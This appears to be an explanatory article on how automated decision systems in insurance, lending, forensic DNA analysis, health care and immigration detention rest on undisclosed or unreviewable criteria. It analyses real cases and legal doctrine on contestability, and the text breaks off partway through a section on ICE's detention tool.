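# Hidden and Unreviewable Criteria in Automated Decision Systems

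## Decision criteria and what it takes to review them

An automated decision system is software, together with the people and procedures around it, that produces or shapes a decision about a person. Insurers use such systems to decide how much care to pay for, banks to decide who gets a loan, employers to sort job applications, and public agencies to set benefits or advise on detention. Each decision rests on criteria, the facts or rules that determine the outcome. Often the person affected cannot find out what the criteria were, and courts and regulators frequently have the same trouble. The organisation may never state them, or it may disclose them in a form that nobody outside it, and sometimes nobody inside it, can use.

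### How a scoring system reaches a decision

Many of these systems work by scoring. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) describes the parts of such a system, using a loan as one of its examples. A bank wants to know whether an applicant will repay, but it cannot observe this when it decides. It can observe inputs, or features, that tend to go with repayment, such as age, salary and the share of available credit already in use. A learning program searches the records of past borrowers whose outcomes the bank knows for the pattern of inputs that best predicts the outcome. This search is called training, and the outcome to predict is the target. Training yields a model, a formula that takes a new applicant's inputs and returns a score, here an estimated probability of repayment.

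To turn a score into a decision, somebody has to choose a threshold and specify what happens for scores above and below it. With a threshold of 0.80, a loan applicant who scores 0.81 gets the loan and one who scores 0.78 does not.

Suppose a bank is deciding whether to lend to an applicant. Let y be the unobserved fact (1 if she will repay, 0 if not), x her true inputs, p(x) the true probability that someone with those inputs repays, and τ the threshold for lending. The best decision that the inputs allow is to lend whenever p(x) > τ. But the bank does not know p and may not know x, so in practice it lends whenever p̂(x̃) > τ, where p̂ is its estimate of p from training and x̃ is what its files record about her. Mistakes can arise because the model's estimate is inaccurate (p̂ differs from p) or because the file is wrong (x̃ differs from x). Even with a perfect model and an accurate file,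 some of the people the bank refuses would have repaid, because p(x) is only the probability of repayment for people with the same inputs. The threshold sets how much of that risk the bank accepts, which Freiesleben and colleagues treat as an ethical choice.

This scheme has no symbol for one further error, which is choosing the wrong target to predict. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) point out that the quality a decision is supposed to depend on is often impossible to measure directly, so developers train on something measurable and the two diverge. Their examples include health costs as a measure of health needs and a school's past results as a predictor of one pupil's grades. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, call any such substitute a proxy. They apply the word to a language model's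 written recommendation and an autonomous agent's output as well as to a numerical score, so a system without a visible score or threshold still has a proxy that someone can question.

### One refusal with two grounds

Consider an invented insurance claim. A woman of 79 breaks her hip and, after surgery, moves to a nursing facility for rehabilitation. Her policy covers care that is "medically necessary". The insurer runs a model trained on the records of earlier patients, with length of stay as its target. The inputs are her age, her diagnosis, how well she walked before the fall and whether anyone lives with her. The model predicts 14 days. On day 14 payment stops, and the insurer writes to her that further rehabilitation is no longer medically necessary. (The real disputes over nH Predict, a program that estimates how long patients will need care after a hospital stay, resemble this one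 in outline.)

The stated criterion is the ground for a decision given in a contract, policy, rule or notice, which here is medical necessity. The operative criterion is the factor or rule that actually determined the decision. A reviewer can look for it by changing one factor and holding the others fixed. Suppose payment would have run to day 20 if the model had predicted 20 days for the same patient with the same nurses' notes. Suppose also that, with the prediction still at 14 days, payment would have been the same even if the notes had described a patient who could not yet stand. Then the prediction decided the claim, and the criterion stated in the letter played no part.

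The same letter could be accurate in another office, where a doctor reads the notes on day 13 and concludes that the patient can manage at home. She would have continued payment if the notes had been worse. The prediction only prompted her to open the file. The patient cannot tell from the letter which of the two happened.

This matters even if the model predicts well, because length of stay reflects the care earlier patients got. Some went home because they had recovered and others because their cover ran out, but the data record only a number of days in both cases. A model can predict that number very accurately and still reproduce an old payment practice. Individual patients also vary around any prediction. If patients like her stay 14 days on average, one might need 25 without the model being statistically wrong, but the policy still entitles her to necessary care.

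### The parts of a meaningful review

A review is meaningful if it can find the operative criterion, check it against the facts, judge whether it is permissible and change the outcome, within the time and means available. Writers differ over how much of this to require. Huang and Grote consider a decision contestable when the person has information she can use as grounds for demanding its revocation. In *Conceptualising Contestability*, Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) also want ways to lodge a challenge and processes for re-examining the decision. The invented claim supports the longer list, because the review fails if any part is missing.

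Suppose the patient cannot find out which criterion decided her case. She reads "not medically necessary" and asks her surgeon to write that she cannot climb stairs. The surgeon's letter is true and relevant to the policy, but it does not address that criterion. A clerk compares a 14-day prediction with a 14-day stay and confirms the refusal. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) says that a job candidate who hears only that an opaque system rejected her "has nothing to challenge". The patient is arguably worse off, because the reason she was given leads her to challenge the wrong thing.

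Suppose she knows about the prediction but cannot see the data behind it. The insurer's file says her husband lives at home, but he died in the spring. Freiesleben and colleagues list similar errors in lending, including an out-of-date job, a duplicated credit entry and a court record belonging to someone else with the same name. Applicants seldom catch these errors because they usually know only the data they entered themselves. The proposed remedy is to show people their data and let them query the model with other values. If changing her entry to "lives alone" produces a prediction of 23 days, the insurer cannot defend the cutoff at 14 without rejecting its own model's prediction. Queries cannot bring out evidence that the model has no input for. If the patient caught an infection on day 9 and lost a week of therapy, a nurse would take that into account, but a model given only facts from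 admission could not.

Checking the facts does not settle whether the criterion was proper. If every input is correct, an appeals officer may verify the calculation and stop there, because nobody in the process has authority to ask whether an insurer that promised necessary care may end payment on a predicted date. Showing that a criterion is improper also takes different evidence from identifying it, as a hiring case discussed by Huang and Grote illustrates. Kyle Behm, who has bipolar disorder, applied for low-skill service jobs, and employers screened him out after personality tests. Proof that a better score would have brought him an interview establishes that the score decided the outcome. To show that the criterion was improper, he still had to show that his illness lowered his score and had little or no bearing on the work.

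A reviewer also needs the power to change the result. Otherwise, the reviewer might agree with the patient on every point but only be able to send the claim back for reprocessing, where the model returns 14 again.

A review that has all the other parts can still fail because of time and money. If the insurer needs eight weeks to decide the appeal, on day 15 the patient either pays the facility herself or goes home. If she later wins, she gets back any savings she spent, but she does not get back the weeks of therapy she missed if she went home. Lyons and colleagues name cost, time and ignorance of legal rights as the barriers that keep people from taking such cases to court. They also cite findings by the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, that some American state governments failed well before cases reached court, by giving no notice of a decision, an inadequate explanation, or too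 little information about how to appeal.

### Who reviews, and what each needs to know

The person affected needs only a few specific facts. In the invented claim, she needs to know that a prediction ended payment, what data is held about her, and where and by when she can appeal, but she doesn't need the program code. Huang and Grote distinguish the information needed to start a review from that needed to overturn the decision, and they ask only for enough to start one. That seems the right standard for a layperson. In their account, she is responsible for spotting an error in her own case, while developers and the organisations that use a model must show that it is reliable overall, which takes statistical training.

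A court needs the grounds for her refusal and the record that supports them. A regulator needs facts that no single file contains, such as how often appeals succeed and how the system's mistakes divide between wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals, and among groups of patients. Cofone and Strandburg call this division the error profile. They argue that organisations can disclose it without revealing trade secrets or helping applicants game the system, and that a lopsided profile should lead to demands for further disclosure. Simple counts could also help expose an operative criterion. If nine payments in ten stopped within a day of the predicted date, whatever the nurses had written, a regulator would have good reason to suspect, even without inspecting the model, that the prediction was deciding claims.

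The organisation's own staff also review decisions, and they may often lack the information they need. Automation moves discretion upstream, as Cofone and Strandburg put it, to the people who design or buy the system, so the employee who signs the refusal may know no more about its basis than the patient does. To review it, she would have to know that the target is days rather than need, which facts the inputs leave out, and how large the prediction errors are. She would also need permission to depart from the predictions. Where an employee has the final say, Huang and Grote note that the person contesting the decision must also learn how the employee used the recommendation. A doctor can misuse a sound prediction or, with care, make up for a poor one.

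### The legal root of the demand for reasons

American law worked out much of this for human officials. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court considered New York City residents whose welfare payments the city had stopped or was about to stop. The city sent recipients a letter with its reasons seven days ahead and let them reply in writing to a higher official, but it offered a full hearing only after payments had ended. The Court held that the hearing must come before payments stop, because a person with no other resources may lose the means to live while waiting, and having to look for subsistence every day makes it harder to fight the decision. It required "timely and adequate notice detailing the reasons", a chance to confront adverse witnesses and present evidence orally, and an impartial decision-maker. The official had to base the decision solely on the legal rules and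 the evidence from the hearing, state his reasons, and identify the evidence he relied on.

The Court found no fault with the content of the city's notices. A letter and a conversation with a caseworker evidently told recipients the legal and factual basis of the department's doubts. This arrangement depended on the caseworker knowing that basis. A caseworker who passes on a model's output might have nothing to add to the letter.

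Justice Black dissented, arguing mainly that nothing in the Constitution's text required such a hearing and that judges who imposed one were doing the legislature's work. He also objected that the government would have to keep paying people it owed nothing, often with no prospect of recovering the money. The majority acknowledged the expense but judged the recipient's need to be greater. An insurer that kept paying for rehabilitation during every appeal would face the same trade-off.

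An older case than *Goldberg*, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943), limits the grounds a court may consider when it reviews an agency's decision. Managers of a utility holding company had bought its preferred shares while the Commission, the federal regulator of securities markets, was considering plans to reorganise the company. The Commission found no fraud, but it approved a plan that made the managers surrender those shares at cost plus 4 per cent interest, because it believed that principles already laid down by the courts forbade such purchases. The Supreme Court held that they did not. The Commission also defended its order by citing its long experience of reorganisations. The Court accepted that such experience might have supported a rule against this kind of trading, but would not uphold the order on that ground because the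 Commission had not relied on it when it made the order. A court must judge an agency's order on the grounds "upon which the record discloses that its action was based", and the agency must disclose those grounds clearly. Courts are less strict with lower courts and Congress. Appeal courts may affirm a lower court that gave the wrong reason, and *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* (Stack, 2007) notes that the Supreme Court regularly upholds statutes on grounds that Congress never stated.

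If the insurer were a public agency, its lawyers could not defend the day-14 cutoff by showing afterwards that the nurses' notes supported discharge. But this rule works only if the record contains the real reason for the decision. If the file contains only the words "not medically necessary", the court will examine medical necessity and never learn of the prediction.

A duty to give the real ground does not guarantee a different result either. Black dissented in *Chenery* too, and complained that the Court was merely asking the Commission for more words. He was partly right. When the case came back in 1947, the U.S. Supreme Court noted that the Commission had "recast its rationale, and reached the same result", and this time upheld the Commission's decision. But the new rationale was the Commission's own, and the Court could test it.

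Neither decision directly binds a private insurer, since *Goldberg* applies a constitutional limit on the states and *Chenery* governs administrative agencies. European law does reach private bodies, but it has gaps. According to *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025), the General Data Protection Regulation's provision on automated decisions covers only those based "solely" on automated processing, so the day-14 refusal could fall outside it if a clerk was genuinely involved. Convention 108, the Council of Europe's data protection treaty, has no such restriction and gives people a right to learn the reasoning behind data processing when the results are applied to them.

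### Criteria withheld and criteria nobody can use

The insurer can prevent review by leaving the prediction out of its letter, so the patient never finds the criterion that was actually used. It can also prevent review while disclosing a good deal. It might enclose sixty pages on the model's statistical design with no mention of her husband, or a sentence saying that guidelines, data and predictive tools informed the decision. The criterion may well be somewhere in those papers, but she cannot check it or argue against it before the deadline.

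Both things happen with and without intent. The letter's template may be older than the software, and the clerk who fills it in may believe that medical necessity was the reason. A vendor may keep a written rule secret in its code, or the criterion may be a pattern that the model learned from data and that nobody wrote down. Cofone and Strandburg distinguish deliberate opacity from technical opacity, and warn that organisations can use technical difficulty as an excuse to withhold information they could disclose, such as the system's objective and its input data. The motive makes no difference to the patient on day 15, but it matters a great deal to the choice of remedy. An insurer can correct an outdated template as soon as someone points it out, whereas one that saves money by staying silent has a reason to continue.

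## How secret program code differs from criteria learned from data

A court can order a company to hand over its software, and someone who reads the code can then find a decision criterion that a programmer wrote as a rule. But if a model learned the criterion from records of past cases, there may be no line of code that states it.

### Three kinds of opacity

Writers on this subject often start from the researcher Jenna Burrell's 2016 classification of three reasons why outsiders cannot see how an algorithm works, which *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) restates. Companies and states may keep a system secret to protect themselves, and sometimes to deceive. People may lack the technical literacy to follow it, since reading and writing code is a specialist skill. Finally, a learning program may work in a way that does not match how people reason. It adjusts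 a formula that combines many inputs at once until the output fits the data (optimisation in high dimensions), whereas a person weighs a few factors at a time and expects each to mean something. *Data over dialogue* (2025) calls this third reason "cognitive mismatch".

According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), Burrell separated the forms of opacity because they need different remedies. A disclosure order deals with secrecy, and an expert witness can make up for a judge's or a patient's lack of technical literacy, but neither removes the mismatch. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) points out that even people competent to understand a machine may be unable to in practice, because it has too many connections and weights for anyone to go through.

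One system can be opaque in several of these ways. Owning a copy of a program seldom helps, Ram (2018) explains in *Innovating Criminal Justice*, because the installed copy is object code, ones and zeros that few programmers can read. The developer keeps the source code, which programmers write and can read. Even a simple rule can therefore be invisible to the agency that applies it. Learned models can be secret too. *Data over dialogue* lists the training data and the training algorithm among what developers keep inside the organisation. The mismatch remains even if a court lifts that secrecy.

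### A written rule in New York's DNA software

In 2010 New York City's Office of Chief Medical Examiner, the city's crime laboratory, developed a program called the Forensic Statistical Tool. It estimated how strongly a sample containing several people's DNA pointed to a particular suspect. *The Right To Confront Your Accusers* (Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues, 2019) reports that investigators used it in about 1,350 criminal cases between 2011 and 2017. For more than five years the laboratory refused to let defence experts examine the source code, even under a protective order that would have barred them from sharing it. In 2016 a federal judge ordered the laboratory to produce the code, and Nathaniel Adams, a defence expert, carried out the first review. According to *Independent Testing of Software Used in the Criminal Justice System*, he found a function that conflicted with the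 method the laboratory had described in testimony, in journals and at conferences.

FST compared how probable the DNA evidence E would be if the suspect had contributed to the sample (the prosecution's hypothesis, Hp) and if he had not (the defence's hypothesis, Hd). The result is a likelihood ratio:

LR = Pr(E | Hp) / Pr(E | Hd)

A ratio above 1 supports the prosecution and a ratio below 1 supports the defence. The program calculated a ratio at each of 15 places in the genome, called loci, and multiplied the ratios together. People carry different variants, or alleles, at each locus. For each locus, the undisclosed function added up how common the sample's alleles were in each of four reference populations. If the total reached 97 per cent in any of them, the program left that locus out.

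Leaving out a locus has the same effect as setting its ratio to 1. Suppose fourteen loci together give a ratio of 500 and the fifteenth gives 0.01. The ratio for all fifteen is 5, which the laboratory's verbal scale described as "limited support" for the prosecution. Without the fifteenth locus, it is 500, or "strong" support. Loci of this kind can matter a good deal to a defendant. When nearly everyone carries the alleles in the sample, a match means little, but a suspect who carries a different allele has evidence that the DNA is not his. The function discarded the locus whichever side it helped, and the program's report did not mention the omission.

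The laboratory put FST into service in April 2011, withdrew it almost at once for repairs, and brought it back in June with the new function, without telling the state commission that had approved the program. An assistant director later swore that the modification "did not affect the methodology of the program" and so needed no submission. To test this, Matthews and colleagues ran FST with the function on and then off, using the 439 DNA mixtures from the laboratory's own validation study. The function dropped data in 104 of them (23.7 per cent), and the change skewed results towards including people whose DNA was not in the sample. They found no evidence that the laboratory meant to disadvantage defendants, and describe the function as a sloppy fix for calculations in which frequencies added up to more than 100 per cent.

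Adams and staff of two defence organisations helped write the study, so it does not come from a neutral party. But outsiders can check the function, because Judge Valerie Caproni unsealed the code at the request of the news organisation ProPublica, which published it (Route Fifty, *Federal judge unseals New York crime lab's software for analyzing DNA evidence*, 2017). The study is weaker evidence about real prosecutions, because the mixtures came from a laboratory and their results cannot show how many defendants would have received a different ratio.

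The review succeeded because the criterion was a rule that a reader could state in a sentence. Adams could compare it with the published method, lawyers could argue over whether it was proper, and other researchers could switch it off and measure the difference. Published descriptions would not have been enough. Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026) point out in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* that a description of a method usually fits many possible programs, and that the legally important detail may be in how a particular program implements it. They use FST as their example when discussing how courts have mostly refused access to the code of TrueAllele, a comparable program.

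### The same order applied to a learned model

Suppose a court makes an equally broad order against the insurer in the invented rehabilitation claim. The patient's lawyer receives the program that trained the model, the program that applies it to new patients, the model's weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how the inputs combine) and perhaps the records of earlier patients. The lawyer may find a line of code that stops payment on the predicted day, but will not find one that explains why the model predicted the fourteenth day for this patient.

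FST's removal rule uses one total and one number, 97. A learned model can be almost as easy to follow if it only adds up weighted inputs. With 50 inputs, it has 50 weights, which someone can read through one by one. The model is harder to follow when the effect of one input depends on the values of others. Fifty inputs form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three, and a flexible model can treat any of these combinations differently.

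In the invented claim, correcting the file to "lives alone" raised the prediction from 14 days to 23. For a patient who already used a wheelchair, the same correction might lower the prediction, because similar patients in the training records moved quickly to permanent care. The nine-day increase therefore can't be assumed to hold for other patients. The lawyer can find out what changed the prediction in one case and still not know what policy the insurer's system follows.

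Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, call a model inscrutable when its rules are so complex, numerous and interdependent that people cannot practically inspect them. They say a model is easier to read if it is linear (a given change in an input always changes the output by the same amount), monotonic (the output always moves in the same direction as an input rises), continuous (small changes in an input never make the output jump) and low in dimensionality (it considers few variables). By their test, which they take from the computer scientist Zachary Lipton, a person understands a model if she can run it in her head and get the right output from the inputs. FST's removal rule jumps abruptly at 97 per cent, but a person can easily run it in her head because it involves so few quantities. She could not do this with a model that has thousands of interacting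 weights, even if every weight were public.

Disclosure still helps, because an expert who has the weights can run the model on as many hypothetical patients as she likes and record how the prediction changes. Cen and colleagues argue that one form of access can often substitute for another, so someone who can query a model freely and has enough computing power and the logs of past use can learn about as much as someone who sees its internal parts. But these tests produce statistical evidence about how the model behaves, whereas Adams could point to the function itself. The lawyer needs an expert to design the queries and defend the conclusions, and the insurer's expert can dispute whether the hypothetical patients resemble real ones.

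This makes it doubtful that deliberate secrecy is the harder problem. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* considers secrecy hard to solve, but expects that self-explaining systems could address both technical illiteracy and the mismatch with human reasoning. In New York, secrecy was hard to overcome, but a single review exposed the rule once the order came. A similar order against the insurer would only begin the work of uncovering its criteria.

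### Retraining, data, responsibility and competition

Both written rules and learned criteria change over time. A reviewer with FST's source code from before and after the 2011 repairs could compare the two versions and see the added function. When the insurer retrains its model on another year of records, every weight may change slightly. The reviewer could list all the changes but would have to run both versions of the model on the same cases to learn whether patients who live alone now get more or fewer days.

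She may not have both versions. Cen and colleagues warn that a company may update or withdraw a model before anyone can examine the version that produced a disputed decision. She also cannot count on rebuilding it, because nearly identical training procedures can produce different models. The patient needs the file of weights that the insurer was using on day 14. If the insurer has overwritten it, a copy of the current software may not reproduce her prediction. Conventional software has versions too, but a developer who keeps the old source code can normally compile the old program again.

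The source code of a learning system reveals little without the training data. The same general-purpose program could train a model to predict hospital stays or loan repayments, depending on the records it is given. Code review can still catch some failures, such as one that Upturn, a nonprofit that works on technology and justice, described in a 2020 brief to a New Jersey court. A coding error in a British police system for predicting gun and knife violence had corrupted the way the program took in its training data. The developer had claimed an accuracy of up to 75 per cent, but the true figure was below 20 per cent.

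That bug was a departure from what the programmers intended. The insurer's program may work exactly as its designers intended, and the fault may lie in the records of patients who went home because their cover had run out. To discover the fault, a reviewer would have to know why earlier stays ended, which the records might not show. She would also need other patients' files, whereas nobody needed another defendant's file to read FST's removal rule. Cen and colleagues report that companies resist disclosure by citing the privacy of third parties.

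A written rule also has an author and usually a date. The New York laboratory could argue that its modification was unimportant, but it could not deny having made it. If someone asks the insurer whether it gives fewer days to patients with a husband at home, the insurer can truthfully answer that nobody there ever adopted such a criterion. That answer could help the insurer in a dispute about what it decided or intended.

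Kroll (2018), in *The fallacy of inscrutability*, rejects opacity as an excuse. He argues that when the people who control a system choose to use it for a purpose, they judge it adequate for that purpose. Others can demand their reasons even if nobody can trace each calculation. He gives the example of a credit model that learns to associate good clothes with high income. Good clothes do not make anyone creditworthy, and a lender that tested the model properly would reject it. Kroll calls the use of inadequate technology malpractice.

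Kroll is persuasive about responsibility. The insurer chose to predict length of stay, chose the records and decided what would happen on the predicted day. It can answer for those choices even though it wrote no rule about husbands. But Kroll's remedy mainly addresses the whole system, and he doubts that a right to individual explanations helps people really understand particular decisions. A patient who shows that the insurer tested its model badly has a strong complaint, but she may still not know what shortened her own stay.

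Trade secrecy normally leaves rivals free to take a product apart to see how it works (reverse engineering) or to arrive at the same invention independently. Cofone and Strandburg argue that both routes work poorly for decision systems. A competitor can buy a manufacturer's product and examine it, but a decision system, whether coded or learned, stays inside the organisation, and each person sees only their own result. A learned model is even harder to reproduce because a rival would need similar data. An insurer collects claims records cheaply in the course of business, while a competitor might find them prohibitively expensive to obtain.

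The law is based on the assumption that a secret that is hard to copy was expensive to develop. Cofone and Strandburg point out that this is often untrue of criteria learned from data. A model that cost little to build may stay secret for a very long time.

### Scorecards, very large programs and mixed systems

Learned criteria are sometimes easy to read. Suppose a bank trains a scorecard with six inputs, each worth a whole number of points, and lends to anyone who scores at least 40. No employee chose the points, but anyone with the card could work out a score by hand. Selbst and Barocas note that models in fields such as credit usually rely on inputs designed by experts, such as length of employment, so each line of the card would have an ordinary meaning. An order to disclose the card would reveal the complete rule.

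The scorecard could still be hard to challenge. Selbst and Barocas distinguish inscrutability from nonintuitiveness, where a reader can see the statistical relationship but cannot make sense of why it exists. They quote the legal scholar Paul Ohm, who imagined marketers choosing which shoes to advertise to someone from the fruit she eats at breakfast. If the bank's card deducted eight points for applying late at night, an applicant could check whether the time on her application was right, but she would find it harder to argue that the deduction was unfair because she would not know what lateness was supposed to indicate. With FST, someone could ask the laboratory why it had chosen to drop loci at 97 per cent and criticise its answer. The bank may have no answer except that people in its records who applied late at night repaid less often.

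Kroll acknowledges that even conventional software, which learns nothing from data, can be difficult or impossible to examine, because there are mathematical limits on what anyone can establish about a program. Size alone can also make a program hard to understand. A benefits system amended over thirty years might contain thousands of rules, with exceptions to the exceptions, and no employee may know them all. Selbst and Barocas make the same point about elaborate bureaucracies, although they think machine learning can be far harder to understand.

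Kroll replies that designers can build such programs so that others can examine them, and that the tests programmers write along the way often serve as a good record of what the software should do. A reviewer of a conventional program can also start from a single case. She can run one claimant's file through the benefits system, see which rules applied, and ignore the thousands that did not. Tracing one patient's record through a large network may show only that nearly all of the weights contributed a little.

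Review therefore depends on whether someone can state the rule that decided the case, not just on whether the system uses machine learning. Many systems contain both written rules and learned criteria. FST was a statistical model with a handwritten exception inside it. The insurer's system combines a learned prediction with a written instruction about what to do on the predicted day. The patient may be able to win by challenging the instruction alone. If it ends payment without regard to the nurses' notes, she can argue that it breaks the promise of necessary care, however the model arrived at 14.

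### Facts that operators can disclose about any model

Cofone and Strandburg consider the problem of technical inscrutability exaggerated, because an organisation can disclose a model's objective and training data even when the model itself is hard to understand. The organisation also chose the type of model, and so how opaque it would be. They add that a model that is easier to understand often performs almost as well, although the difference varies from case to case.

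The insurer could state in two sentences what its model predicts and which four inputs it uses, and the patient would see that the model ignored everything the nurses had written since she arrived. A regulator with the training data could also find out how many of the earlier stays had ended because cover ran out, and none of this would require interpreting the model's weights.

These disclosures describe only the system, not the individual decision. Two patients could receive the same two sentences even if the diagnosis had shortened one prediction and an outdated entry about a husband had shortened the other. Only a query with corrected entries, like the one that produced 23 days, would reveal the difference. The model's complexity may excuse an insurer from stating a general rule it does not have, but it does not prevent the insurer from running such a query.

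## Criteria that are never stated

An insurer can rerun a prediction with corrected entries only if somebody there knows that the prediction decided the claim. Often no policy, notice or staff manual mentions the factor that determined the decision. The factor may come from the target the developers chose, an input that stands in for something else, the threshold, a change somebody made after launch, or the written instructions given to a language model.

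A criterion may go unstated because somebody knows about it and hides it, because the people who built the system chose it without noticing what it would do in practice, or because a model picked it up from data without anyone choosing it. Statistics about outcomes can show that a criterion was at work but rarely who knew about it. To prove concealment, a critic needs evidence of what people knew, such as memos, testimony or a filing with a regulator.

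### Health costs in place of health needs

American hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals and insurers use software to rank patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used products. The researchers had the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. They also had the software's inputs, its scores and the outcome it was built to predict, which outsiders rarely get to see.

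The software used a year of insurance claims (age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, drugs and costs, but not race) to give each patient a risk score. Its stated purpose was to find people with complex health needs, but it was built to predict total medical spending in the following year.

Sicker people usually cost more, but Black patients in the data cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Possible reasons, according to the paper, include difficulty getting transport or time off work, lower trust in the health system, and the way doctors treat Black patients. Whatever the cause, software that predicts spending correctly will give a Black patient the same score as a healthier White patient.

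The researchers tested for bias by asking whether patients with the same score R had the same average outcome Y, whatever their race:

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White]

Black and White patients with the same risk score had roughly the same later costs but not the same health. At the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. At the 97th percentile of risk, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. The software would have passed a test that checked only its cost predictions, and the industry used that kind of test. The Society of Actuaries had compared ten widely used products by how accurately they predicted costs.

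The study's best-known figure is that removing the bias would raise the proportion of automatically selected patients who are Black from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The researchers got this figure from a simulation, not by giving the software a new target. They repeatedly swapped healthier White patients just above the cutoff for sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients on either side were equally ill.

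In a separate experiment, they tested the effect of the target by training new models in the same way on different targets and trying them on patients whose data had not been used in training. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost, 21.0 per cent when it was the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7 per cent when it was the number of active chronic conditions. This experiment is better evidence about the target than the simulation, because little else changed between the models. The simulated figure is higher, probably in part because the simulation compares patients by the illnesses they turned out to have, which no hospital knows in advance.

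Doctors could have corrected the ranking but mostly did not. The hospital referred patients above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who saw further information and considered whether to enrol them. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. The figure would have been 18.3 per cent if patients with similar scores had been picked at random, and 26.9 per cent if those with the worst predicted health at each score had been picked.

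The manufacturer chose cost deliberately, and Obermeyer and colleagues call the choice reasonable, since these programmes exist partly to save money. Nobody seems to have noticed the racial effect. After finishing their analysis, the researchers contacted the company, which repeated the work on its own data from 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. A new target that combined health with cost then reduced the excess illness among Black patients, compared with white patients with the same scores, by 84 per cent, and the researchers and the company agreed to keep working on a better one. The published numbers describe the older version, so they are not evidence about what hospitals use today.

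Other targets have the same problem. The paper points out that hiring software may predict supervisors' ratings, which can reflect the supervisors' prejudices, and that policing software predicts recorded crime, which depends partly on where police look.

### Inputs that stand in for something else

An operator can leave a characteristic out of the inputs and still have a system that responds to it. In the invented rehabilitation claim, the insurer's model has an input for living alone but none for sex. Suppose that 60 per cent of women and 30 per cent of men in the claimant's age group live alone, and that living alone always adds nine days to the prediction. If men and women are otherwise alike, the model will predict 0.3 × 9 = 2.7 more days for women on average, even though nobody at the insurer decided to treat the sexes differently.

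This may be proper. A patient with nobody at home may need longer in a facility, and that may explain the difference between men and women. But an insurer that told a regulator "we do not use sex" would be telling the truth while leaving out most of what the regulator wanted to know.

Cofone and Strandburg recount that Amazon built a machine-learning program to screen CVs, tested it, and found that it systematically disadvantaged women, reproducing the technology industry's existing bias. By their account, nobody chose this bias as a criterion. Amazon could find it because it could compare results across many CVs, which a rejected applicant could not do.

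### Thresholds that depend on other people

The hospital in Obermeyer and colleagues' study automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile. Such a cutoff limits the number of places, and so the cost, but does not define how ill a patient must be to qualify. If a practice with many very sick patients joins the hospital's scheme, a woman at the 97th percentile may drop to the 95th, even though her health and score have not changed, and would then need a doctor to put her forward.

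She would not normally receive a notice explaining this. She may not know that the programme exists, and if she asks why she is not in it, "your risk score was too low" would be accurate but unhelpful, because selection also depends on the number of places and how ill everyone else is. The administrators who set the cutoff know the number, so they cannot say that nobody chose it. It is less clear whether they think of it as a rule about who gets care, since it can look like a budgeting decision.

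### Allstate's plan for car insurance prices

Car insurers are supposed to base their prices on how much a driver is likely to cost in claims. In Maryland, Allstate asked regulators to approve a pricing plan that also used what it described as a "retention model", meant to stop customers from cancelling when their prices rose sharply. The Markup (2020), a news organisation that covers technology, analysed the filing with the consumer group Consumer Reports. After the regulators asked questions, Allstate gave them thousands of pages, including the plan's effect on each customer. Insurers normally withhold such data as a trade secret.

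Allstate's plan gave each customer a new ideal price, then limited how quickly the customer's actual price could move towards it. The limit depended on what the customer was already paying (The Markup, 2020). For example, two drivers might both have an ideal price of $3,000 (the dollar amounts here are invented). One pays $1,500 now, and the plan caps her increase at 5.02 per cent, so her new price is about $1,575. The other pays $2,500 and could face a far steeper rise, perhaps all the way to $3,000. The difference in treatment comes from their current bills. Customers due a price cut would have got at most 0.5 per cent off.

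In a letter to state insurance commissioners, Consumer Reports (2020) called the proposal a "risk model" that used dozens of variables on customers' propensity to pay or to cancel after a sharp price increase. The Markup found that this seemingly complex model would simply have made big spenders pay more. The largest increases would have fallen disproportionately on men, people aged 41 to 62, and people in communities that were more than 75 per cent nonwhite. The Markup thought the age pattern probably arose because that age group already had the highest median prices.

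Allstate knew that its formula dealt with customers' reactions, because it gave that as the formula's purpose. It is less clear that Allstate concealed this. It told Maryland's regulators, though it gave the details only after they asked, and they rejected the plan over concerns about "price optimization", the practice of setting prices partly by what customers will tolerate. Drivers received no comparable explanation, so a customer with a higher bill could not have known how much of it was due to her driving and how much to her willingness to keep paying.

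In The Markup's (2020) report on a lawsuit by Texas drivers, Allstate called the analysis misleading because the Maryland plan "was never used", and said that its pricing complied with state law. The objection is fair, so the study is good evidence of what the plan would have done but much weaker evidence of what anyone paid. The Markup (2022) found similar algorithms in ten other states but had no customer data from them, so it could not establish whether they worked the same way. The same article covered documents alleging that Allstate overcharged loyal Californians by $1 billion. Allstate has denied ever using price optimisation in California, according to the campaign group Consumer Watchdog.

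### The detention tool that stopped recommending release

People can also add a criterion to a system years after it goes into use. Since 2013, officers of U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) have used the Risk Classification Assessment program when deciding whether to detain someone before an immigration hearing. Where the law leaves ICE a choice, a person seeking release must convince an officer that they are not dangerous and will probably attend their hearings.

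A class action in New York challenged how ICE's office there made these decisions. *Opinion & Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (Hellerstein, 2020) gives the plaintiffs' account of the program. The program could originally recommend release, release on bond (a sum the person loses if he fails to appear), detention without bond, or referral to a supervisor. ICE removed the bond recommendation in 2015 and the release recommendation in mid-2017, so the program could then only recommend detention without bond or refer the case to a supervisor.

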